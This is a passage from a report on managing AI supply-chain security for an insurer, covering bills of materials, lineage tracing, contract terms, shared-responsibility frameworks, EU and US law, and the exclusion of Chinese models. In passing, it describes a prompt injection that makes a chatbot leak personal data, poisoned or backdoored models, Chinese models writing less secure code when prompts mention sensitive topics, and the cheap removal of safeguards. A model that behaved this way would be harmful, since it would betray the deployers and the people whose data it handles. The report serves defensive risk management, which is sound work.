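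Automatic tools can turn such documentation into a bill of materials, but they can't supply facts that the publisher never wrote down. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for Hugging Face models. These had all of the required structure but limited information specific to AI. A buyer who checks only that a bill of materials is in a valid format could therefore accept one that contains almost nothing about the model's data.

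These studies mostly measure completeness, which anyone can do by counting blank fields. Accuracy is much harder to measure, because finding a false entry usually requires the training data or the developer's internal records. If regulators or customers penalise only blank fields, suppliers have an incentive to fill them with guesses. The rule that separates "unknown" from "withheld" helps because it gives honest suppliers an acceptable alternative to guessing.

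### The traceability gap

Cesarano and Monperrus call a component traceable if somebody can list and verify everything it came from and everything that came from it. Tracing a component's origins helps to find the cause of a fault, and tracing what came from it shows who else is affected.

Sheh and Geappen describe how food manufacturers record the batch numbers of their ingredients. If a batch turns out to be contaminated, the supplier can warn every manufacturer that received it, and each manufacturer can then recall only the affected products.

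AI has no equivalent, as the LAION-5B case showed. Developers used this dataset of five billion captioned images to train Stable Diffusion and other widely used image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in it. The researchers recommended that developers retire models trained on the dataset and stop distributing them where feasible. But no system connected the dataset to those models, so nobody could automatically produce a list of them.

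A model's origins can be hard to trace because it can have several parents and because quantized copies often keep the original's name. A merged model inherits from every model that went into it, and a distilled model from both its teacher and the data used for distillation. Cesarano and Monperrus also propose recording decisions, such as the safety score a version had to reach before release, because changing that threshold can change which version customers get even if the training stays the same.

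Small gaps in the records add up quickly. Suppose a bad dataset went into three base models, each with 20 fine-tuned versions, and each of those has five quantized copies. That makes 300 copies. Tracing one back to the dataset requires three records: from copy to fine-tuned version, from there to the base model, and from the base model to the dataset. If each record exists 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of having all three is

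0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%.

On average, a search would miss almost half of the 300 copies, even though most publishers had kept records.

The lineage field in the G7 list could provide these links, but only if publishers identify parents by hash or another exact identifier and somebody collects the lists in one place. A program could then reverse the links to find every model whose publisher declared a particular dataset as an ancestor. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, model cards and proposed bills of materials currently describe individual components without connecting them. They also think that current attestation formats cannot properly represent models with several parents.

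Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that suppliers exchange signed claims that reveal as little as possible. A provider might state that its model doesn't descend from a particular version of LAION-5B, without naming the datasets it did use. The recipient would still have to trust the provider, but it would be easier to hold the provider accountable for a signed false statement than for silence.

### The dispute over disclosure

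The most familiar reason providers disclose little is trade secrecy, since a competitor could learn from the choice and proportions of data. Some data licenses also forbid disclosure. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other companies and may gain customers by being open. A developer that competes chiefly on model quality could lose more. The case for secrecy is strongest for exact data mixtures and weakest for facts such as the version of a public dataset, which gives a competitor little that it couldn't guess.

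Copyright gives providers a more immediate reason for caution. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A provider that names its sources may be giving evidence to people who will sue it. This is a weak objection to the public summary, because one of the law's stated purposes is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. But the risk of being sued does explain why the summaries are vague about the facts an analyst wants. A confidential answer to a customer may be fuller, although a court could still order the provider to produce it.

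Disclosure can also help attackers. They can use a list of packages to choose which known flaws to try, and a list of crawled websites to choose where to plant text. Split-view poisoning, for example, was practical because the image datasets were public lists of web addresses, but the remedy was to disclose more by adding hashes.

Keeping the package list for the insurer's open-source gateway secret would achieve little, because attackers can already read the code. Keeping a fraud filter's exact rules secret is more useful, because a dishonest claimant could use them to write a letter that passes. CISA and its partners accept limits on who receives a package list, as long as authorised customers and their security tools can still get it.

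Finally, the lists may go unread. The G7 group concedes that a bill of materials is "not sufficient" by itself, and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. After either of the malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026, a company could have found its affected systems in minutes if its lists were searchable, but might have needed days if they were stored as PDFs. A supplier can save more time by stating in an advisory whether a flaw affects its product, since many products contain a flawed package but never run the faulty part.

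That reply works better for packages than for the AI-specific fields. A scanner can look up a version number, but a person has to read a paragraph about data collection to judge whether it is reassuring. The insurer should therefore ask for only as many of those fields as its staff will use.

### Who should see what

Most of these objections are to public disclosure. They have less force when the supplier can choose or limit its readers.

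| Audience | What it can learn | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public | Summaries, model cards, system cards | Suppliers reveal the least here |
| Customers | Package lists, test results and subcontractors, under a confidentiality agreement | Small customers may lack the power to insist or the staff to check |
| Auditors | The data and training records themselves | The supplier often chooses and pays the auditor, and customers may see only the conclusion |
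| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand, with fines for refusal | They may be unable to share what they learn, and may not ask about a particular customer's risks |

Only an auditor among these would routinely check a list against the things it describes. A short report from an independent auditor who had searched the provider's data could be more useful to the insurer than a long questionnaire that the provider had filled in.

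Public disclosure lets outsiders find problems that the supplier doesn't suspect, which other forms of disclosure can't easily do. The Stanford researchers could examine LAION-5B because it was public. If the dataset had been private, the images they found might never have come to light, because a regulator would have had to think to ask about them.

The insurer can use different routes for different facts, depending on what it needs each fact for. It needs the gateway's full package list to run through its own scanner. It doesn't need to see the provider's data mixture if an auditor it trusts has examined the data. It needs the names of subcontractors that can read claimants' letters because it may have to act within hours of a breach at one of them. If a supplier still answers "withheld", the insurer can treat the fact as unknown in its ranking and limit what that component can read or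 change.

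## Setting requirements and dividing responsibility with providers

The insurer needs no one's permission to restrict what a component reads or changes, but other defences depend on a supplier. For example, only the contractor can keep intruders off its training machines, and only the provider can see who has logged in to its servers. The insurer therefore has to turn its findings into requirements and, where it has a contract with the supplier, include them in it.

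### From a threat to a contract term

A usable requirement states the threat, the party able to act on it, the measure, the evidence that the party took it, and what follows if it didn't. A clause such as "The provider shall maintain appropriate security and promptly report any material incident" can't be tested, because it contains no measure or deadline and the provider alone decides which incidents are material.

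A testable version of the second half might read: "The provider shall notify the insurer within 24 hours of first suspecting that an intruder has reached a system that stores the insurer's data or a key to it." In the Fireworks AI breach, Notion heard that customer data might be involved a month after Fireworks discovered the first intrusion. A provider could argue under the vague clause that such an incident became material only at the end of that month. The testable clause would require notice within a day if the provider suspected from the start that the intruder had reached the customer's data or keys. The customer would also get more false alarms and need somebody to read them.

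NCSC-NZ lists a key question for each threat, such as how a supplier makes sure nobody has tampered with its training data. These are good opening questions, but a supplier can answer them with "we follow best practice", so the insurer can instead ask for the hash of every file the supplier received and a record of who changed what afterwards.

The table gives contract terms for the insurer's three ranked threats. It assumes the insurer buys a paid edition of the gateway from the company that maintains it, since without that purchase there would be no contract.

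| | Malicious dependency | Poisoned model | Breach at the provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | A tampered gateway release reads letters or alters payments | Someone at the contractor alters the claims or the weights | An intruder reads claimants' letters |
| Party able to act | Gateway company | Contractor | Provider |
| Measure | A second person approves every change to the release rules | Train on the insurer's claims with fixed-order settings | Delete letters after 30 days; report suspected intrusions within 24 hours |
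| Evidence | A build record for each release, and a quarterly export of the rules and approvals | The script, settings and hashes, so that the insurer can repeat the run | A yearly independent audit of deletion, and two practice notices a year |
| If it fails | The insurer may end the contract and get a refund | The contractor repeats the work unpaid, and the insurer keeps the old model | The provider pays to inform claimants, and the insurer may leave |

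For the poisoned model, the insurer asks for work it can repeat. It could also ask the contractor to guarantee that the model has no backdoor. The guarantee might make the contractor pay if someone found one later, but neither side could check on delivery that it was true. A small contractor might be unable to pay for a $4 million loss, so the insurer should ask what the contractor's liability insurance covers.

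A practice notice tests both the provider and the insurer. The provider sends a test warning at an unannounced time, and the insurer measures how long its staff take to revoke the provider's keys. A 24-hour deadline achieves little if the warning goes to a former employee's mailbox.

Contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at one year's fees. If the insurer pays the provider $120,000 a year and a breach costs the $1 million assumed earlier, the provider would pay at most $120,000, leaving the insurer with $880,000. With a 2% chance of a breach each year, the uncovered loss averages $17,600 a year. If the provider wanted $30,000 a year to raise the cap to $1 million, refusing would save the insurer money on average, but paying might still be worthwhile if a single loss of $880,000 could ruin it.

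### Who does what under each form of supply

The insurer already uses an open model on its own servers, a version of it that a contractor fine-tuned, and a hosted model. It could also buy a finished claims application from a vendor. The table gives a reasonable division of duties for each.

| Duty | Self-hosted open model | Model fine-tuned by a contractor | Hosted model | Finished application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
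| Data | Insurer; the publisher for the original training data | Insurer prepares the claims; contractor protects its copy | Insurer limits what it sends; provider protects what it keeps | Insurer limits what staff enter; vendor protects it |
| Weights | Insurer, after download | Contractor until delivery, then insurer | Provider | Vendor or its model supplier |
| Software | Insurer | Contractor for training; insurer for serving | Provider for serving; insurer for the gateway | Vendor |
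| Access | Insurer | Each for its own systems | Provider for its servers; insurer for its keys | Vendor builds the controls; insurer sets permissions |
| Monitoring | Insurer | Contractor during training; insurer in use | Provider for intrusions; insurer for the quality of replies | Vendor for intrusions; insurer for results |
| Incident notice | Often nobody upstream | Contractor | Provider | Vendor, including for its suppliers |

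A publisher of open weights usually doesn't know who downloaded them, so it can't write to the insurer about a problem. An engineer at the insurer has to follow the publisher's announcements instead.

Responsibility for the weights passes from the contractor to the insurer at delivery, and the contract should specify exactly when that occurs. The delivery note could include the model's hash. If the file's hash later differs from the one in the note, the change happened on the insurer's side. If the hashes match but the model is faulty, the parties should look at the contractor's work or the base model.

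With a finished application, the insurer has only one company to call, but delays can add up as news of an incident passes from that company's suppliers to the insurer. Suppose the vendor rents a model from a provider, which rents servers from a cloud company, and each contract allows 24 hours to report an incident after learning of it. The insurer might then hear three days after the cloud company did. It could ask the vendor to arrange for any supplier that stores claimants' letters to notify the insurer directly.

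### How published frameworks divide the work

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) warned in 2025 that it is increasingly hard to determine who is responsible when an AI system fails, because so many parties contribute to it. To address this, CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides a system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Under the framework, each component within these layers should have exactly one accountable party.

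CoSAI's main example is a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal details from a database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is responsible for isolating its customers' systems from one another. The application developer is responsible for the filters and for giving the chatbot access to the personal details. The deployer is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may see, and having a plan for incidents. With responsibilities divided this way, the four parties can discuss which control failed and who should repair it.

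Microsoft's model for its Azure cloud has three layers: platform, application and usage. CoSAI, which is comparing its own product with others, objects that three-layer models don't address who governs training data. The objection is fair because the company that trained a model is often not the one that rents out the servers. Oracle A-Team's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* makes the same point. When a customer rents only infrastructure, it assigns the physical processors, the virtualization software and the network to the cloud provider. When the model comes from another party, it tells customers to find out whether that party remains responsible for the model's integrity.

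The European standards body ETSI announced a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal, and it assigns requirements to roles such as developers, system operators and data custodians. Developers who find a threat they can't resolve must tell the system operators, and anyone who chooses a poorly documented component must be able to justify the choice. CoSAI's framework is better for deciding who is accountable, and ETSI's standard for deciding what that party must do. The insurer can save time by citing ETSI's numbered provisions in a contract instead of drafting its own.

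CoSAI also advises asking model providers for model cards, documentation of training data, results of bias and attack tests, and an SBOM. It advises asking cloud providers for a summary of penetration tests, commitments on incidents, and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines whether security controls worked over a period. The insurer should check the scope of any such report, because an audit of only the service that answers customers' requests might not have covered the research machines through which attackers entered Fireworks.

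CoSAI does not always follow its principle of a single accountable party. Its summary table marks the application layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed" for a customer that rents only infrastructure. For highly autonomous agents, CoSAI says that the agent platform provider and the application developer share accountability.

Several duties have no natural owner under any of these frameworks:

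- Warning everyone who downloaded an open model, or a copy of it, about a flaw.
- Testing combinations of components from different suppliers. Each supplier tests its own part, so this usually falls to the deployer.
- Keeping a retired hosted model available so that somebody can investigate an old decision.
- Paying for losses above a liability cap. CoSAI leaves consequences and remedies to laws and contracts.

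The insurer should write its own name beside each of these unless a supplier has agreed in writing to do it.

### Should duties follow control?

The usual principle is that whoever controls a component should be responsible for it. This works well for repairs, since a party can't fix something it can't change. Judged by this principle, some of CoSAI's assignments are odd. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering, but once the insurer has downloaded an open model, the provider can't control whether the insurer removes the filters. CoSAI also makes the developer of a finished application accountable for the documents the system retrieves, but if the insurer uploaded the policy documents itself, it is better placed to keep them correct.

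The principle works less well for warnings. The insurer controls whether its assistant uses the hosted model, but the provider may be the only one who knows that somebody has altered the model. The duty to warn should fall on whoever has the information, even if they can no longer fix the problem. For example, a publisher can't recall downloaded weights, but it can announce that one of its training datasets was poisoned.

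It doesn't work for compensating outsiders. A claimant who receives a letter with the wrong appeal deadline can't find out whether the base model, the contractor or a policy document caused the error. In a case that CoSAI cites, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The insurer should likewise expect to compensate its claimants first and then try to recover the money from a supplier. It chose to use the assistant, and it is the only company in the chain that the claimant has dealt with.

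Control can also change without a new contract. Under CoSAI's scheme, the claims assistant is "human-approved" as long as a handler checks every payment. If the insurer let the assistant pay small claims alone, more responsibility for its behaviour would move to the companies that built the application and the agent platform. Those companies may not have agreed to the change, or even know about it.

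### Volunteers, small customers and disclaimers

Volunteers maintain many of the packages in an AI system but owe their users almost nothing, since open-source licenses typically provide the software "as is", without warranty. The insurer can't require a volunteer to answer a security questionnaire, and pressing too hard can do harm. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that one unpaid volunteer had maintained for years. Unknown accounts had pressed the volunteer to work faster and accept help, and a helper who gradually gained the volunteer's trust planted the backdoor.

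For such a package, the insurer is the party able to act. It can review updates itself, pay a company for a supported version, fund the maintainer, or stop using the package. Funding the maintainer is often the cheapest way to get a flaw fixed, but the insurer should treat the money as a contribution, since a $5,000 donation doesn't oblige the maintainer to meet a 24-hour deadline unless they agree to one.

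Small deployers often can't change their contracts with providers. A local insurance broker with 12 employees will probably have to accept a large provider's standard terms. CoSAI's implementation plan would not help much, since it calls for a committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of five layers, which would require half the firm's staff. The broker can still compare several providers' standard terms before choosing, particularly on retention, training and notice. It can also buy through a reseller or trade association that has negotiated better terms. If the terms are still poor, it can send less data. For example, it can leave out claimants' names so that it depends much less on the provider's promise to protect them.

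Some providers disclaim responsibility for what customers build. This is reasonable when the provider can't foresee the use, but less so when it advertises its model for insurance claims and then excludes claims decisions in its terms. An insurer should read the exclusions before its engineers start work, because a prohibited use could leave it without support, compensation or access.

### What the law requires in December 2026

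| Law | Who has the duty | Main duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Protect them against poisoning, evasion and other attacks | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Those providers and their suppliers | Agree in writing on information, access and assistance | The same dates |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Warn authorities within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
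| EU Cyber Resilience Act, components | The same manufacturers | Check components from third parties | 11 December 2027 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products and components | Compensate people for harm from defects | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| OMB memo M-26-05 | Heads of US federal agencies | Keep an inventory and set their own security rules | 23 January 2026 |

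Article 15 of the AI Act (official text on EUR-Lex) requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs that cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement it requires, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

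The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to two dates. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the earlier date applies to uses listed in an annex to the Act, and the later one to AI in products that other EU rules already regulate. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

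The insurer's assistant may not be high-risk. The annex lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so a tool that drafts letters about house fires probably falls outside it. But if the insurer later used the assistant to price health policies, the insurer could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The original provider would then normally have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The insurer therefore needs to check for such a disclaimer before changing the assistant's purpose.

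Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security. It must send them a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for that, so the insurer still needs its own notice clause.

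The company that sells the gateway would count as a manufacturer in the EU, but the insurer wouldn't if it built the assistant only for its own use. A hosted model sold purely as an online service is also generally outside the Act, although it can count as part of a product that needs it to work. From December 2027, manufacturers must also check the components they build in, including code from volunteers, who have no such duties if they publish it outside any commercial activity.

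The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability because a hacker exploited the defect, and it can't exclude its liability by contract.

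The directive would rarely help in the insurer's case. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, which is what a claimant suffers from a wrong appeal deadline. Only individuals can claim under it, so the insurer couldn't use it against the contractor and would still rely mainly on its contract terms and caps for protection.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required most insurers to include certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers, such as a duty to help during incidents. Contracts for critical or important functions also need audit rights and an exit plan. This gives insurers some bargaining power, because they can tell a reluctant provider that the law requires the clause. In the United States, state insurance regulators adopted a model bulletin in 2023 that calls for insurers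 to check outside AI suppliers and to seek audit rights where appropriate.

**US federal purchasing.** Agencies used to need a standard form from software producers attesting to secure development. Vought (2026), director of the White House budget office (OMB), rescinded that policy in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling the old process "unproven and burdensome" but giving no data. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of software and hardware. They may use the form or require producers to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM) on request. For a cloud platform, the SBOM should describe the software actually running.

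Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the practical effect as a shift from uniform requirements to requirements that vary by agency. An agency can now ask for evidence that fits its own risks. But a supplier may face a dozen different questionnaires, and a private buyer can no longer assume that a federal supplier has signed the standard form.

### Excluding suppliers by country

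A buyer could also refuse all components from certain countries. On 20 November 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued for refusing Chinese open-weight models in some settings (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace such equipment.

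The chairs have good evidence, detailed in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), that American companies use Chinese models widely. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US-based infrastructure for an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash has made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. It told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

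Much of the report's other evidence concerns different dangers. It relies on a September 2026 advisory in which the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models. If the accusation is true, the developers broke the American companies' terms of use, but that doesn't make the copies dangerous to run. The report also describes an attack on South Korean banks with a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, and a Zhipu model whose safeguards could largely be removed for an estimated $4,400. Criminals can use these models whether or not the insurer does, so choosing another supplier wouldn't reduce that threat.

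The most relevant evidence for a deployer is that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Researchers found this by testing, which supports inspection, but a test without those topics would have missed it.

The 12 recommendations described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, a bill of materials for AI, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The recommendations don't bind the insurer. The White House framework for reviewing new models doesn't restrict open models after release, and officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese ones in August (Axios, *What Trump's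 AI framework means for China*, 2026). A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

The best argument for exclusion is that inspection can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor, so a buyer has to consider who made the model and what a government could force that company to do. This argument is stronger for a hosted service or automatic updates, which the supplier can change at any time, than for a file that the insurer downloaded and froze, because later government pressure on the developer can't alter that copy.

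The best argument against relying on exclusion is that a product's brand doesn't reliably show where its model came from. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A rule against Chinese brands would have let Composer 2 through. Exclusion therefore needs the same lineage records as inspection. It also doesn't stop attackers from poisoning web pages that American developers crawl. And it treats very different companies alike, although Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds a wide range of actors behind China's open models.

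Proposals published in War on the Rocks take a middle course. Model hubs would have to document where models came from and scan them for known signs of poisoning, and NIST could offer a safety certification for model weights. Certification would help buyers who can't run their own tests, but scanning for known signs would miss new attacks.

The choice should depend heavily on what the component can do. Suppose, for illustration, that a model from an excluded country has a 0.5 percentage point higher chance per year of a harmful backdoor. For the insurer's claims assistant, with an assumed loss of $4 million, avoiding that added risk is worth $20,000 a year, which may be less than the cost of switching models. For a system that helps control a power grid and could cause a $1 billion loss, avoiding it is worth $5 million a year, so exclusion makes sense even without proof of a backdoor. The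 insurer could instead inspect the model, limit its permissions, and have a tested replacement ready in case the law changes.

### Accepting the analysis and reopening it

The person who accepts a finished analysis should not have written it. They can test it in an afternoon or two:

1. Choose 20 packages at random from the installed system and look for each one on the map. If the system has 200 packages and the map omits 20 of them, this has about an 89% chance of finding at least one omission.
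2. Take the highest-ranked threats and check that each has a party, a measure, evidence and a consequence. Ask the named owners whether they know about it.
3. Open the evidence. It should concern the version now in use, and a policy document alone should not count as proof that anyone followed the policy.
4. Replay a real attack. For the October LiteLLM release, the reviewer would ask which control would have stopped it, who would have received the warning, and which keys they would have revoked.
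5. Find the list of things that nobody examined, and the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk.

The reviewer should reject an analysis that omits a component with access to money or claim files, or that leaves a high-ranked threat without an owner. Smaller gaps can go on a list with deadlines. The reviewer can accept a weak probability estimate if the analysis labels it as weak and shows what would change if it were wrong.

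Acceptance should apply only to the system as it was that day. These events reopen the analysis:

| Event | What to check again | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version, including a quantized copy or an edited template | Hashes, test results, and anything tuned to the old version | Before use |
| New supplier, owner, subcontractor or license | Who can read and change each component, and whether the contract still covers them | Before the change, if the notice allows |
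| Incident upstream | Installed versions, exposed keys and data, and whether to disconnect | The same day |
| New permission or purpose | The invariants, the ranking and the legal duties | Before the change |
| A year without any of these | The whole map, and the contacts for incident notices | On a fixed date |

A new version doesn't always require a full analysis. If a gateway release only corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation, an engineer can confirm and record that in ten minutes. ETSI's standard advises developers to treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of the model and test its security again. The insurer can agree with each supplier in advance on what counts as major, for example any change to the weights, the filters or the companies that can read the insurer's data.

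For each supplier, the insurer should also name one person to receive notices of these events and a deputy to cover holidays, and give both the authority to disconnect the component without waiting for a meeting.
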